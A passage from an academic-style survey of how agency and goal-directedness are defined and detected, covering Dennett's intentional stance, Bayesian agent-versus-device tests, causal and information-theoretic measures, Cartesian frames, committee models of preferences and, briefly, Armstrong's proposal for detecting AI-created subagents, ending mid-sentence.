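Activity can also continue without a maintenance goal. A program whose only achievement goal is to find a proof will search forever if no proof exists. A payroll program that starts itself every month pursues a new achievement goal each time. Franklin and Graesser's account of drives covers cases like these more easily, because they treat specific goals as serving drives that the agent has all along. A cat's goal of catching a particular mouse ends when it catches the mouse, but its hunger comes back and it hunts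 again.

An agent that maintains a value isn't necessarily spontaneous. A reactive agent acts only after something has gone wrong, so its surroundings prompt each action. A proactive agent comes closer to spontaneity because it acts before anything goes wrong, though what it has sensed may still prompt the prediction it acts on.

### Errands, fortunes and rocks

If a definition of agents treated every goal as a value to maintain, it would leave out a person whose only aim is to post a letter. Redescribing her aim as keeping it true that she has posted the letter would ignore the effort of posting it and cover only the time afterwards, when it can't stop being true.

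An open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, has no final state to reach and no level to return to. Some apparent maximisers are maintaining a level, as the economist Herbert Simon suggested when he argued that firms often seek satisfactory profits rather than the highest possible ones. But a program that maximises a sum of rewards needn't have any level that counts as enough, so a definition of "agent" meant to cover it has to include systems that maximise a total as well as those that maintain a level.

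The rock poses the opposite problem, because it keeps its shape for thousands of years and nobody thinks it has a goal. If p is "the rock has this shape", □p may be true for as long as anyone watches. Baral and colleagues' distinction between maintaining something and not even trying helps here, because a rock that loses a chip doesn't grow it back, however long the environment leaves it undisturbed.

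This doesn't exclude the rock completely. When pressed gently, it bends very slightly and springs back, much as the marble returns to the bottom of its bowl. Requiring a separate sensor would exclude both. Requiring the system to use energy would also exclude the rock, but not a candle flame, which burns fuel continuously and regains its shape after a light puff of air. The flame also helps to keep itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns. Enactivists who derive an agent's norms from self-maintenance therefore need their further condition that the system changes how it interacts with its surroundings in order to keep going. The flame doesn't meet this condition, because it does nothing to escape a draught that may put it out.

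## Is agency in the system or in the observer's description?

Someone can say that a candle flame wants to stay alight, and no amount of watching will prove them wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking instead whether describing a thing as an agent helps to predict what it will do. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this kind of description reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no deeper fact to discover. Dennett denied that this puts agency in the observer's mind, although it seems to.

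### Three stances

Dennett described three stances for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. In the design stance, they ignore the physics and assume the thing will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to do whatever best serves those wants.

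All three stances work on a chess computer. Someone could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits (the physical stance) or by reading its program line by line (the design stance). It is far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and look for the strongest move (the intentional stance). This shortcut fails if the program has a bug, whereas the physical stance would still work.

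Dennett insisted that the patterns people find this way are real. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement a stockbroker makes while ordering shares by telephone, using only physics. They would miss that he could have placed the same order in other words, with the same effect on the market. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if no one has noticed the pattern. He accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, and that there might be no further fact that makes one of them right.

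This leaves open how much better the intentional description has to be, and what it has to be better than. Several researchers have tried to answer these questions with mathematics.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. They describe a device by a rule that takes inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it does what best serves the goal apart from occasional mistakes. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, Bayes's rule gives

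P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer is considering, and M_d is the same average for devices.

Suppose a robot on a grid moves right five times, towards a lamp. A model in which the robot wants to reach the lamp gives each move a probability of 0.9, and a model in which it picks one of four directions at random gives each move 0.25. The odds favour the agent model over the random one by (0.9/0.25)⁵, or about 605 to 1. But a model in which the robot goes right with probability 0.95, wherever the lamp is, predicts the moves better still. The odds favour this model over the agent model by (0.95/0.9)⁵, or about 1.3 to 1.

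Someone has to move the lamp to tell the two models apart. If the lamp is now on the left and the robot turns round, the agent model again assigns the robot's first move a probability of 0.9. The device model assigns a total of only 0.05 to the three directions other than its preferred one, so the probability of that move is about 0.017. That move brings the overall odds to about 41 to 1 in favour of the agent model.

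The result depends on which devices the observer thinks of, since a device with the rule "move towards the lamp" could match the agent at every step. Dennett thought a thermostat could be described either way, as the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues agree, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The physical stance suits a falling stone better, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead is easier to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

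Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted to their last move and whatever was in front of them, which allows about 280 trillion different rules even without random errors. The odds below follow from the probabilities the paper reports.

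| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon gave stronger odds than the direct one to the magenta balloon, presumably because it was longer and so provided more evidence. The calculation therefore measures how confident an observer should be that something is an agent, not how much agency it has.

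In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. For the same movement, the odds were about a trillion to one in favor of a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but hundreds of trillions to one in favor of an agent if the observer assumed that agents change them occasionally.

A deeper difficulty arises if the observer considers every possible program as a device and gives more weight to shorter ones, as would be ideal. One of those programs takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the fixed length of that program to the description, so no amount of behaviour can raise the odds in favour of the agent above a certain limit.

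Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, since planning is slow. But this penalty doesn't count the time agent models spend planning, so almost everything might now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose handicapping agents, for example by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. The observed system doesn't determine the size of this handicap, which fits their view that agency is relative to an observer.

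### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency by experiments like moving the lamp. In the paper, an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

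Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can set off to the left or the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

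If p were 0.25, the same choice would succeed only 30% of the time, and the mouse would do better to set off to the left. An agent would switch once it had a chance to learn this.

The full procedure builds a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects:

1. The experimenters choose their variables, which here are the mouse's choice (D), its position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). They hold all but two variables fixed, change one of the two, and see whether the other responds. This gives them D → X → U.
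2. They add a "mechanism" for each variable: the rule by which the mouse chooses, the slipperiness of the ice (p) and the usual place of the cheese (q). They change p or q for many trials in a row, so that the mouse can learn. If its rule changes, they draw an arrow to the rule from the mechanism they changed.
3. They cut some of the links to find out why the rule responds. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing beyond it to explain why the mouse adapts to q. The experimenters also check that the mouse stops adapting to q if its choice no longer affects where it goes.
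4. An arrow that passes both checks in step 3 connects a goal to a decision. The experimenters therefore label the cheese as the goal and the mouse's choice as the decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right agents and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation. No real mouse does this, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the procedure works on one, though it may. The procedure can also mistake two agents for one when they have exactly the same goal, as a robot and the person it helps might.

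A thermostat fails this test. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they hold that a program trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended and its policy is fixed, but that the training process is. Ashby's homeostat seems to come closer to passing by itself, because it tried new settings after he reversed one of its connections.

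A bacterium that swims by an inherited rule may get the same result as the thermostat. If sugar became poisonous, the individual might keep swimming towards it and die, while its descendants evolved to avoid it. By this test, the bacterium together with natural selection would then be an agent, but the bacterium alone would not. This is awkward for anyone who considers a swimming bacterium a clear case of an agent. It also means that, before running the test, an observer has to decide whether to include a system's history.

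### Scoring a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. MacDermott also worked on *Discovering Agents*, but he and his later co-authors object that it never defines which variables are mechanisms. If someone leaves the mechanism variables out of a mouse's graph, the earlier paper's procedure finds no agent, even though the mouse hasn't changed.

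Their score measures how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour, compared with assuming that it chooses at random:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

"MEG" stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. U is the goal, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and π is the system's actual policy. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The term π′ is the behaviour predicted from the goal. Agents with the same goal can differ in skill, so there is a π′ for each level of success, and each is as random as possible while achieving that level. The score uses the π′ that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.

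Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting π′ also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random choice between two options gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because perfect avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident.

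Doubling every number in the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, which makes it hard to compare a mouse with a chess player.

If nobody knows the goal, a program can search for the utility function that fits best. MacDermott and colleagues tried both the known-goal and unknown-goal versions in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where wind tended to blow the agent towards a cliff. They enlarged the target from one square to four, and for each size they scored a policy that was optimal for that target.

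| Squares in the target | Score for the known goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They attribute the fall in the second column to the fact that more policies succeed when the target is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The slight rise at the end doesn't fit this explanation. The third column stays high because the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest target squares, which looks like pursuit of a smaller target that is harder to reach.

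The score's main weakness is that it compares the goal only with random choice. In the robot and lamp example, this is like making only the comparison that favoured the agent by 605 to 1 and leaving out the device that beat it. A robot that always goes right would score very well as long as the lamp stayed on the right.

The score also depends on which variables the goal can be about. If these include the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, so a clock counts as perfectly goal-directed towards ticking. If someone leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence against one.

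### Reading beliefs into a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows exactly how a system's internal states change, and ask whether those states can stand for beliefs. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about hidden features of the world. When an input moves the system to a new state, that state has to stand for the belief that Bayes's rule would produce from the old belief and the input.

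An earlier paper on these maps, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), interprets a simple machine as inferring a coin's bias from flips. Suppose the machine just counts heads and tails. The usual map interprets a count of three heads and one tail as a range of beliefs about the coin's chance of heads, with an average of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. After another head, the average becomes 5/7, as Bayes's rule requires. If the machine sometimes failed to count a head, this map would no longer be consistent.

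On this interpretation, such a machine has beliefs but doesn't use them. To add goals, Biehl and Virgo use "partially observable Markov decision processes" (POMDPs), problems in which a decision-maker has only partial information about the state of the world, can influence that state, and receives rewards that depend on what happens. One can interpret a system as solving a POMDP if its states consistently track beliefs about the hidden state and it always takes the best action given those beliefs. An agent is then the system together with the interpretation.

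The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true. Someone could connect the counting machine to a light switch and still interpret it as learning about a coin. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) similarly allows a machine to be coupled to one environment while it "believes" that it is coupled to another. Biehl and Virgo even allow a machine with no outputs to be interpreted as influencing the world.

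The approach is inspired by Dennett but drops his main criterion. An interpretation has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to help anyone predict anything. This seems to let in too much. If the reward is always zero, all actions are equally good, so it seems that almost any machine could count as solving the problem. But the definition also requires exact Bayesian reasoning, which would probably exclude most animals. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one example and don't claim that all agents are rational. Someone still has to decide which problems are worth attributing to a system, and Dennett's criterion of usefulness is an obvious way to do it.

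The word "interpretation" may suggest that this approach doesn't describe what a system really is. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes "as-if" agency as the idea that researchers studying agency shouldn't ignore thermostats, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack some important property. They can then work out which beliefs and goals fit a thermostat without claiming that it has any.

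### Reference frames

Abel and colleagues argue from difficulties like these that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. The frame has four parts: a boundary for the system, a set of variables for working out what causes what, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

The argument doesn't depend only on the boundary. For causes, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who admit that the result of their test depends on the choice of variables. If the experimenters leave the cheese out of their model, the test identifies the mouse's position as its goal. For goals, Abel and colleagues argue that every system with outputs has some goal that fits. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock could be described as having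 the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts is also unclear. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but the rule it follows stays the same.

Abel and colleagues are right that someone has to make these choices, but their argument doesn't show that the choices are arbitrary, as they claim. A train's speed also depends on a frame. It may be 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to a seated passenger, yet both are facts about the train, and a rule converts one into the other. They have no such rule for agency, and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

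Some frames are also better than others. Someone who thinks the rock wants to look like a rock can't predict anything that physics doesn't predict more simply. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's criterion could become a principle for choosing between frames by how well they predict or explain. Under such a principle, the observer would choose which frames to compare, but the system's behaviour would determine how well each one does. Agency would still be relative to an observer, but the observer couldn't decide at will whether a system has it.

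### The case for looking inside

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would mean that agency isn't an objective feature of a system. Abel and colleagues accept that consequence, so the objection clarifies what is at stake more than it refutes their view.

One argument is that behaviour can't show whether something is an agent. The best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, so results don't reveal what a player is capable of. Systems that act in the same way can also work very differently inside, so people who judge by performance may mistake mimicry for agency.

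The poker example counts only against judging a player by one game. Someone could still test her behaviour by dealing her a thousand hands or, following Kenton and colleagues, by changing the rules to see whether she adapts. The argument about different internal workings is harder to answer, because it applies even if two systems would act alike in every possible situation.

Kagan and colleagues propose sorting systems by how they process information:

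- Class I systems react to each input directly and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states, so their past inputs affect how they respond, but the rule for combining past and present stays fixed.
- Class III systems change that rule as a result of their own activity.

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all Class III systems are. Their example of Class II is a kind of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. The brains of people with this condition transform visual information in complicated ways, but Kagan and colleagues hold that the transformation itself is fixed.

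It isn't always clear which class a system belongs to. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" as Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" as Class II, although engineers usually use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. A thermostat that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C needs a little memory, because at 20 °C the heater may be on or off depending on which limit the room reached last. That memory would put the thermostat in Class II, but someone who ignored it could reasonably choose Class I.

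The line between Class II and Class III has a similar problem. Suppose a thermostat widens its range by a tenth of a degree each time it turns on the heater. If the width of the range is part of its rule, the thermostat changes its own rule and belongs in Class III. If the width is part of its internal state, a single fixed rule updates the whole state, and the thermostat belongs in Class II. This applies Abel and colleagues' point about adapting to the inside of a system. Kagan and colleagues could reply that engineers usually agree on what counts as part of the rule, but this agreement is itself a choice of frame.

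*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* offers another reason to look inside a system, arguing that predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals doesn't explain what produces it. Among others, it criticises the work of Kenton and colleagues and of Biehl and Virgo. It distinguishes four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and being the source of one's own acts. It also argues that researchers who start at the lowest level may ignore whatever their theory can't explain at the higher ones. This seems a fair complaint about theories that claim to explain agency, but many of these tests aim only to detect it. The complaint also fits Biehl and Virgo less well than the others, since their method begins with a system's internal dynamics.

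### A black hole and a lookup table

On Dennett's approach, there is no point in saying that a black hole is trying to get bigger, even though it grows by swallowing whatever comes close enough. Physics describes a black hole with very few numbers, such as its mass and spin, and assuming that it wants to grow wouldn't help anyone predict how fast it will do so. Orseau and colleagues' falling stone is the same kind of case.

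The black hole also fails Kenton and colleagues' test. If swallowing matter made black holes shrink, they would still swallow just as much. Including the process that created the thermostat helped it pass, but doing the same for the black hole doesn't help, because the star that formed it would have collapsed anyway.

MacDermott and colleagues' score can more easily be misleading. A black hole has only one option, so its score is zero. But if someone models the path of a nearby rock as a decision between falling in and moving away, a rock that always falls in scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always gets the cheese. The method requires trying other policies in the same environment, and nobody can make the rock move away. That is a good reason to reject this model, although the formula alone doesn't rule it out.

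Kagan and colleagues' classes do not clearly settle the question. A black hole's pull on the next piece of matter depends on how much it has already absorbed. It belongs in Class II if its mass is part of its state, but in Class III if its mass is part of the rule by which it responds. Kagan and colleagues could still deny that it is an agent, because belonging to Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

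A lookup table poses the opposite problem, because it can behave like an agent with almost no internal processing. A hypothetical table could list a strong move for every possible course of a chess game. Orseau and colleagues' method would give it exactly the same odds of being an agent as a program that worked out the same moves, and Dennett's criterion would favour the intentional stance for both. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a similar hypothetical machine that held conversations to argue that behaviour doesn't settle whether something is intelligent.

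Kenton and colleagues' test seems to exclude the original table, whose entries would stay the same if someone changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game. It would not exclude a larger table that also covered what to do after losing several games this way, because that table's moves would adapt as a learner's do. Kagan and colleagues can exclude even the larger table, because it applies one fixed rule to everything that has happened so far. A learning program that made the same moves as this table in every situation could still be in Class III. No experiment on the moves alone could tell the two apart, so the behavioural and internal approaches disagree here.

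The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem to. Russell and Norvig estimate that the chess table would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Anything that plays chess well and fits in a room must therefore choose its moves using something far more compact than such a table. So even people who think that only a system's internal workings matter can learn a good deal about them by watching how the system behaves in enough different situations.

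## When is part of an agent itself an agent?

An agent may have parts that seem to act for themselves. One way to decide whether such a part is an agent is to apply the same definition to it as to the whole. Franklin and Graesser do this with Sumpy, a program that looks after the files on a Unix computer. Its Wanderer component moves from directory to directory, Compressor compresses files, Back-Up makes copies, and Sleepy puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy.

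All four components pass the test. Each can use Unix commands to inspect the file system and act on it. Each has its own simple agenda, runs continuously, and affects what it will sense next. Sumpy as a whole also passes, so it is both a single agent and a system of four agents. The test excludes most parts of most programs. For instance, a subroutine that adds up file sizes runs when something calls it and then stops, much like the payroll program.

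### Horizontal and vertical layers

Sumpy's design comes from robotics. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) proposed controlling a robot with layers, each of which adds an ability to the ones below. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's outputs, but the lower layer keeps working. For example, one layer might stop the robot from bumping into furniture, another might make it wander, and a third might steer it towards anything that looks like a drinks can. If the third layer were removed, the robot would still wander without hitting anything. Brooks's laboratory used this design for Herbert, a robot meant to collect soda cans from people's desks. Franklin and Graesser count each of Herbert's layers as an agent.

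Herbert's layers are horizontal, meaning that each can sense and act for itself. In a vertical design, only the lowest layer senses the world and only the highest acts on it. For example, a robot's bottom layer might turn camera images into a map, its middle layer might plan a route, and its top layer might drive the wheels. The middle layer would neither sense the room nor move anything in it. Franklin and Graesser think layers like these are unlikely to be subagents.

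This verdict depends on what we take the planner's environment to be. Sumpy's environment is a file system, so perhaps the planner's could be the rest of the robot. The planner would then sense maps and act by issuing routes, which would affect the maps it received later because the robot would have moved. A better reason to exclude it may be that it has no agenda of its own. If finding good routes counted as an agenda, a calculator would also have one, since it finds correct sums.

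The horizontal layers raise a different problem, because Compressor can suppress what Wanderer does. Franklin and Graesser reply that a person in a jail or a lift is still autonomous despite having less freedom of movement, since any environment limits what an agent can do. The comparison works well for Brooks's design, because suppression blocks a layer's outputs but leaves the layer running. It works less well if Compressor always blocks everything Wanderer does, because Wanderer's actions would then no longer affect what it sensed, and it would fail the definition.

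### Minsky's agents

Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1985) uses the word "agent" for much smaller parts. Minsky wanted to explain intelligence without assuming it, so he described the mind as a society of agents, each doing something so simple that it "needs no mind or thought at all". Franklin and Graesser suspect that many of these parts don't meet their definition of an agent.

Minsky's agents don't meet the definition, probably because each one does a small step when other parts activate it and then waits, which makes it more like a subroutine than like Wanderer. Mindlessness can't be the reason, because a thermostat is also mindless and does meet the definition. Minsky's explanation of the mind doesn't need its parts to be agents in this stricter sense. If every part had a mind of its own, he would have to explain those minds too.

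Barandiaran and colleagues' definition would exclude Sumpy's components along with Sumpy, because a programmer set the norms for all of them. Some parts of living things are better candidates for agency. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium maintains its own membrane and steers its own movement. But the chase may benefit the body more than the cell, so the cell is a hard case for the same reason as the turtle laying her eggs.

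### Tables of options

These tests can show that a part is an agent, but not how its choices contribute to what the whole does. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe that relationship mathematically. A Cartesian frame is a way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment. It consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a rule that gives the outcome of each combination:

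C = (A, E, ·), where · : A × E → W

W is the set of possible outcomes. We can write a frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each state of the environment. To simplify Sumpy, suppose Wanderer can either move to a new directory or stay, and Compressor can either wait or take over.

| | Compressor waits | Compressor takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Wanderer moves | new directory | file compressed |
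| Wanderer stays | same directory | file compressed |

In this frame, Wanderer is the agent and Compressor is part of its environment. In the right-hand column, suppression makes both of Wanderer's options lead to the same outcome. Compressor can guarantee that a file gets compressed, but Wanderer can't guarantee any single outcome.

We can also treat the two components together as the agent. In this simplified case, the environment has only one state, and the pair can combine its choices in four ways. Two of these combinations have the same outcome, a compressed file. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options that always have the same outcomes as a single option, so the pair has three options: new directory, same directory, and file compressed.

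Wanderer is a subagent of the pair because its choices help to determine which of these three options the pair takes. The general definition works in the same way. Let D be the frame of the larger agent, and E its environment. C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if there is another table whose rows B are the smaller agent's options, whose columns F are the possible contributions of everything else that helps determine D's choice, and whose entries are options of D, such that C is equivalent to the frame with agent B, environment F × E, and outcomes

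b ◇ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e

Here b ⋆ f is the option that D takes when the smaller agent chooses b and the rest of D contributes f. That option and e, the state of D's environment, together determine the outcome. "Equivalent" means that the two frames match once duplicate rows and columns are removed.

There are two special cases:

- A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team. Together with the rest of the team, it can produce any of the larger agent's options, but its own choice only narrows them down. When Wanderer moves, the pair either reaches a new directory or compresses a file.
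- An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. If Wanderer commits itself to never staying in the same directory, it loses the bottom row of its table. The committed Wanderer is an additive subagent of the original one.

A system that has made a commitment can count as a subagent of its earlier self, though this may seem odd. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant argues that we should think of team membership and commitment mainly as one concept, partly because one simple definition covers both. Garrabrant and colleagues give this some support by proving that any subagent relation can be broken down into a commitment followed by membership of a team. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* illustrates this with children deciding whether to play baseball or football. Once they commit to football, the group has fewer options, and Alice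 the football player is one member of that more limited group.

But the relation also has a consequence that no ordinary part has. In an example from *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice and Bob have to choose between cake and pie. Alice, who is in charge, can pick cake, pick pie, or leave it to Bob. Her table is

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks cake | cake | cake |
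| Alice picks pie | pie | pie |
| Alice leaves it to Bob | cake | pie |

As a member of the team, Alice is its subagent. If she commits to not leaving the decision to Bob, the last row disappears and the two columns become identical. This leaves a choice between cake and pie whose outcome doesn't depend on the environment, which is exactly the team's own frame. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice. A car and its wheel can't each be part of the other, so the subagent relation evidently compares what agents can bring about rather than what they are made of.

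Garrabrant and colleagues also start by assuming an agent that can freely choose among its options, and their frames don't include persistence or, in general, goals. In one example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, in rain, cloud or sun. If we swap the frame's rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent and the driver becomes the environment. Cartesian frames can therefore describe how Wanderer's choices fit into Sumpy's, but we need another test to establish that Wanderer is an agent and the weather isn't.

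### A committee with vetoes

The theory of preferences gives another reason to look for subagents. Someone who would pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apple would be three pence poorer and back where they started. People often argue that a system must maximise a single utility function to avoid this kind of waste. In 2019, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued that a committee with no utility function of its own can also avoid it, if each member has a utility function and a veto.

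Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give an example in which they share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell will swap mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose we try to describe the pair with one utility function by giving equal utility to any two toppings they won't swap in either direction. Mushroom then equals anchovy, and anchovy equals pepperoni, so mushroom must equal pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so no such function exists. Nobody can exploit them with a cycle of swaps, though, because every swap they accept makes both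 better off.

Wentworth argued that this also works in reverse. If a system's preferences over a finite number of options never go round in a circle, we can always find a committee with the same preferences. We find a set of complete rankings such that the system prefers one option to another exactly when every ranking does, and make each ranking a member of the committee. For the three toppings, Lorell's and Wentworth's own two rankings are enough: anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom; and pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy.

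Wentworth began by asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. A market is hard to exploit, but its behaviour depends on how wealth is divided among its traders, and each trade changes that division. Two markets with the same prices and total holdings may therefore make different trades next, because their past trades divided the wealth differently. Modelling the market as a committee allows for this, and Wentworth suggested that a person might be such a committee too.

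A market contains traders whatever model we use, but it is less clear that a person contains a committee. Imagine someone who eats alone, swaps mushroom for pepperoni, and keeps whatever she has when the other choice is anchovy. We know from the argument that two subagents would behave as she does. So would three, if the third ranked pepperoni first and mushroom last, because it would never veto a swap the other two accepted. We therefore can't tell from her swaps how many subagents she has, or whether she has any. To find out, we would have to look for parts of her that separately track and pursue different toppings, much as Franklin and Graesser looked for Wanderer's own sensors and actions.

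### Why a committee might merge

Wentworth and Lorell later argued that such committees have a reason to become a single utility maximiser. Nate (no surname given) had persuaded Wentworth that the earlier argument left out contracts. For example, Wentworth could agree not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy if Lorell agreed not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, the swaps would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

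This contract may not suit both of them if one swap comes up more often than the other. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then receive one offer, which is pepperoni with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4. Wentworth and Lorell propose choosing at random whether each veto lapses, with probabilities that leave the chance of anchovy unchanged.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Lorell's average utility | Wentworth's average utility |
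|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Wentworth gives up his veto, and Lorell gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |

Lorell should reject the simple contract because it lowers his average from 2.375 to 2.25. The randomised contract raises both averages by 0.125 and leaves the pair with preferences that fit a single utility function. If Lorell's veto lapses, they prefer pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. If it doesn't, they prefer both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but won't swap either one for the other, so we can give anchovy and pepperoni equal utility.

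Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever a system prefers option A to option B but has no preference between a third option, C, and either of them. Any system whose preferences never follow this pattern already has a utility function. Committees can therefore be expected to keep making contracts until they behave as one maximiser, unless the members can't agree on which contract to sign.

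They present the argument as informal and list several problems with it. The members must share beliefs about which offers will come. The members also plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, which is strange for a single set of people, though it makes sense if a designer or evolution sets their preferences in advance. Someone who thinks ahead might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of trading it for something better, and its value to them would then change as time ran out.

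Enforcement is also a problem. If Lorell is holding an anchovy pizza when someone offers pepperoni, he would do better to break the contract. A committee whose members can't bind themselves may therefore not become a single maximiser. This could be one reason many economists doubt that real markets behave like one. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if markets don't, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

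Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that the subagents disappear. Wentworth and Lorell still have different tastes after they sign the contract, and each can still act without the other. The contract changes only whether an observer who sees just their trades has any reason to describe them as two agents.

### Finding subagents by their influence

People also use "subagent" for an agent that another agent creates to pursue the creator's goals. Such a subagent needn't be physically inside its creator. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong (2015) considers how to find one without knowing what it looks like. He was thinking of superintelligent AI, which he expected to be easier to detect than other agents because of its effect on the world. He proposes taking everything that exists around a certain moment and defining the agent as the part that would be most valuable to know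 about or change.

To make this more precise, he imagines a system that wants only to gather resources. It receives a complete description of the moment but can pass only a little information to a copy of itself, which will then act. It would almost certainly mention any powerful rival, because rivals use up resources. Alternatively, the system could change a few details of the world, and we could see which ones it chose.

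A powerful subagent would show up in the same way, with some extra signs:

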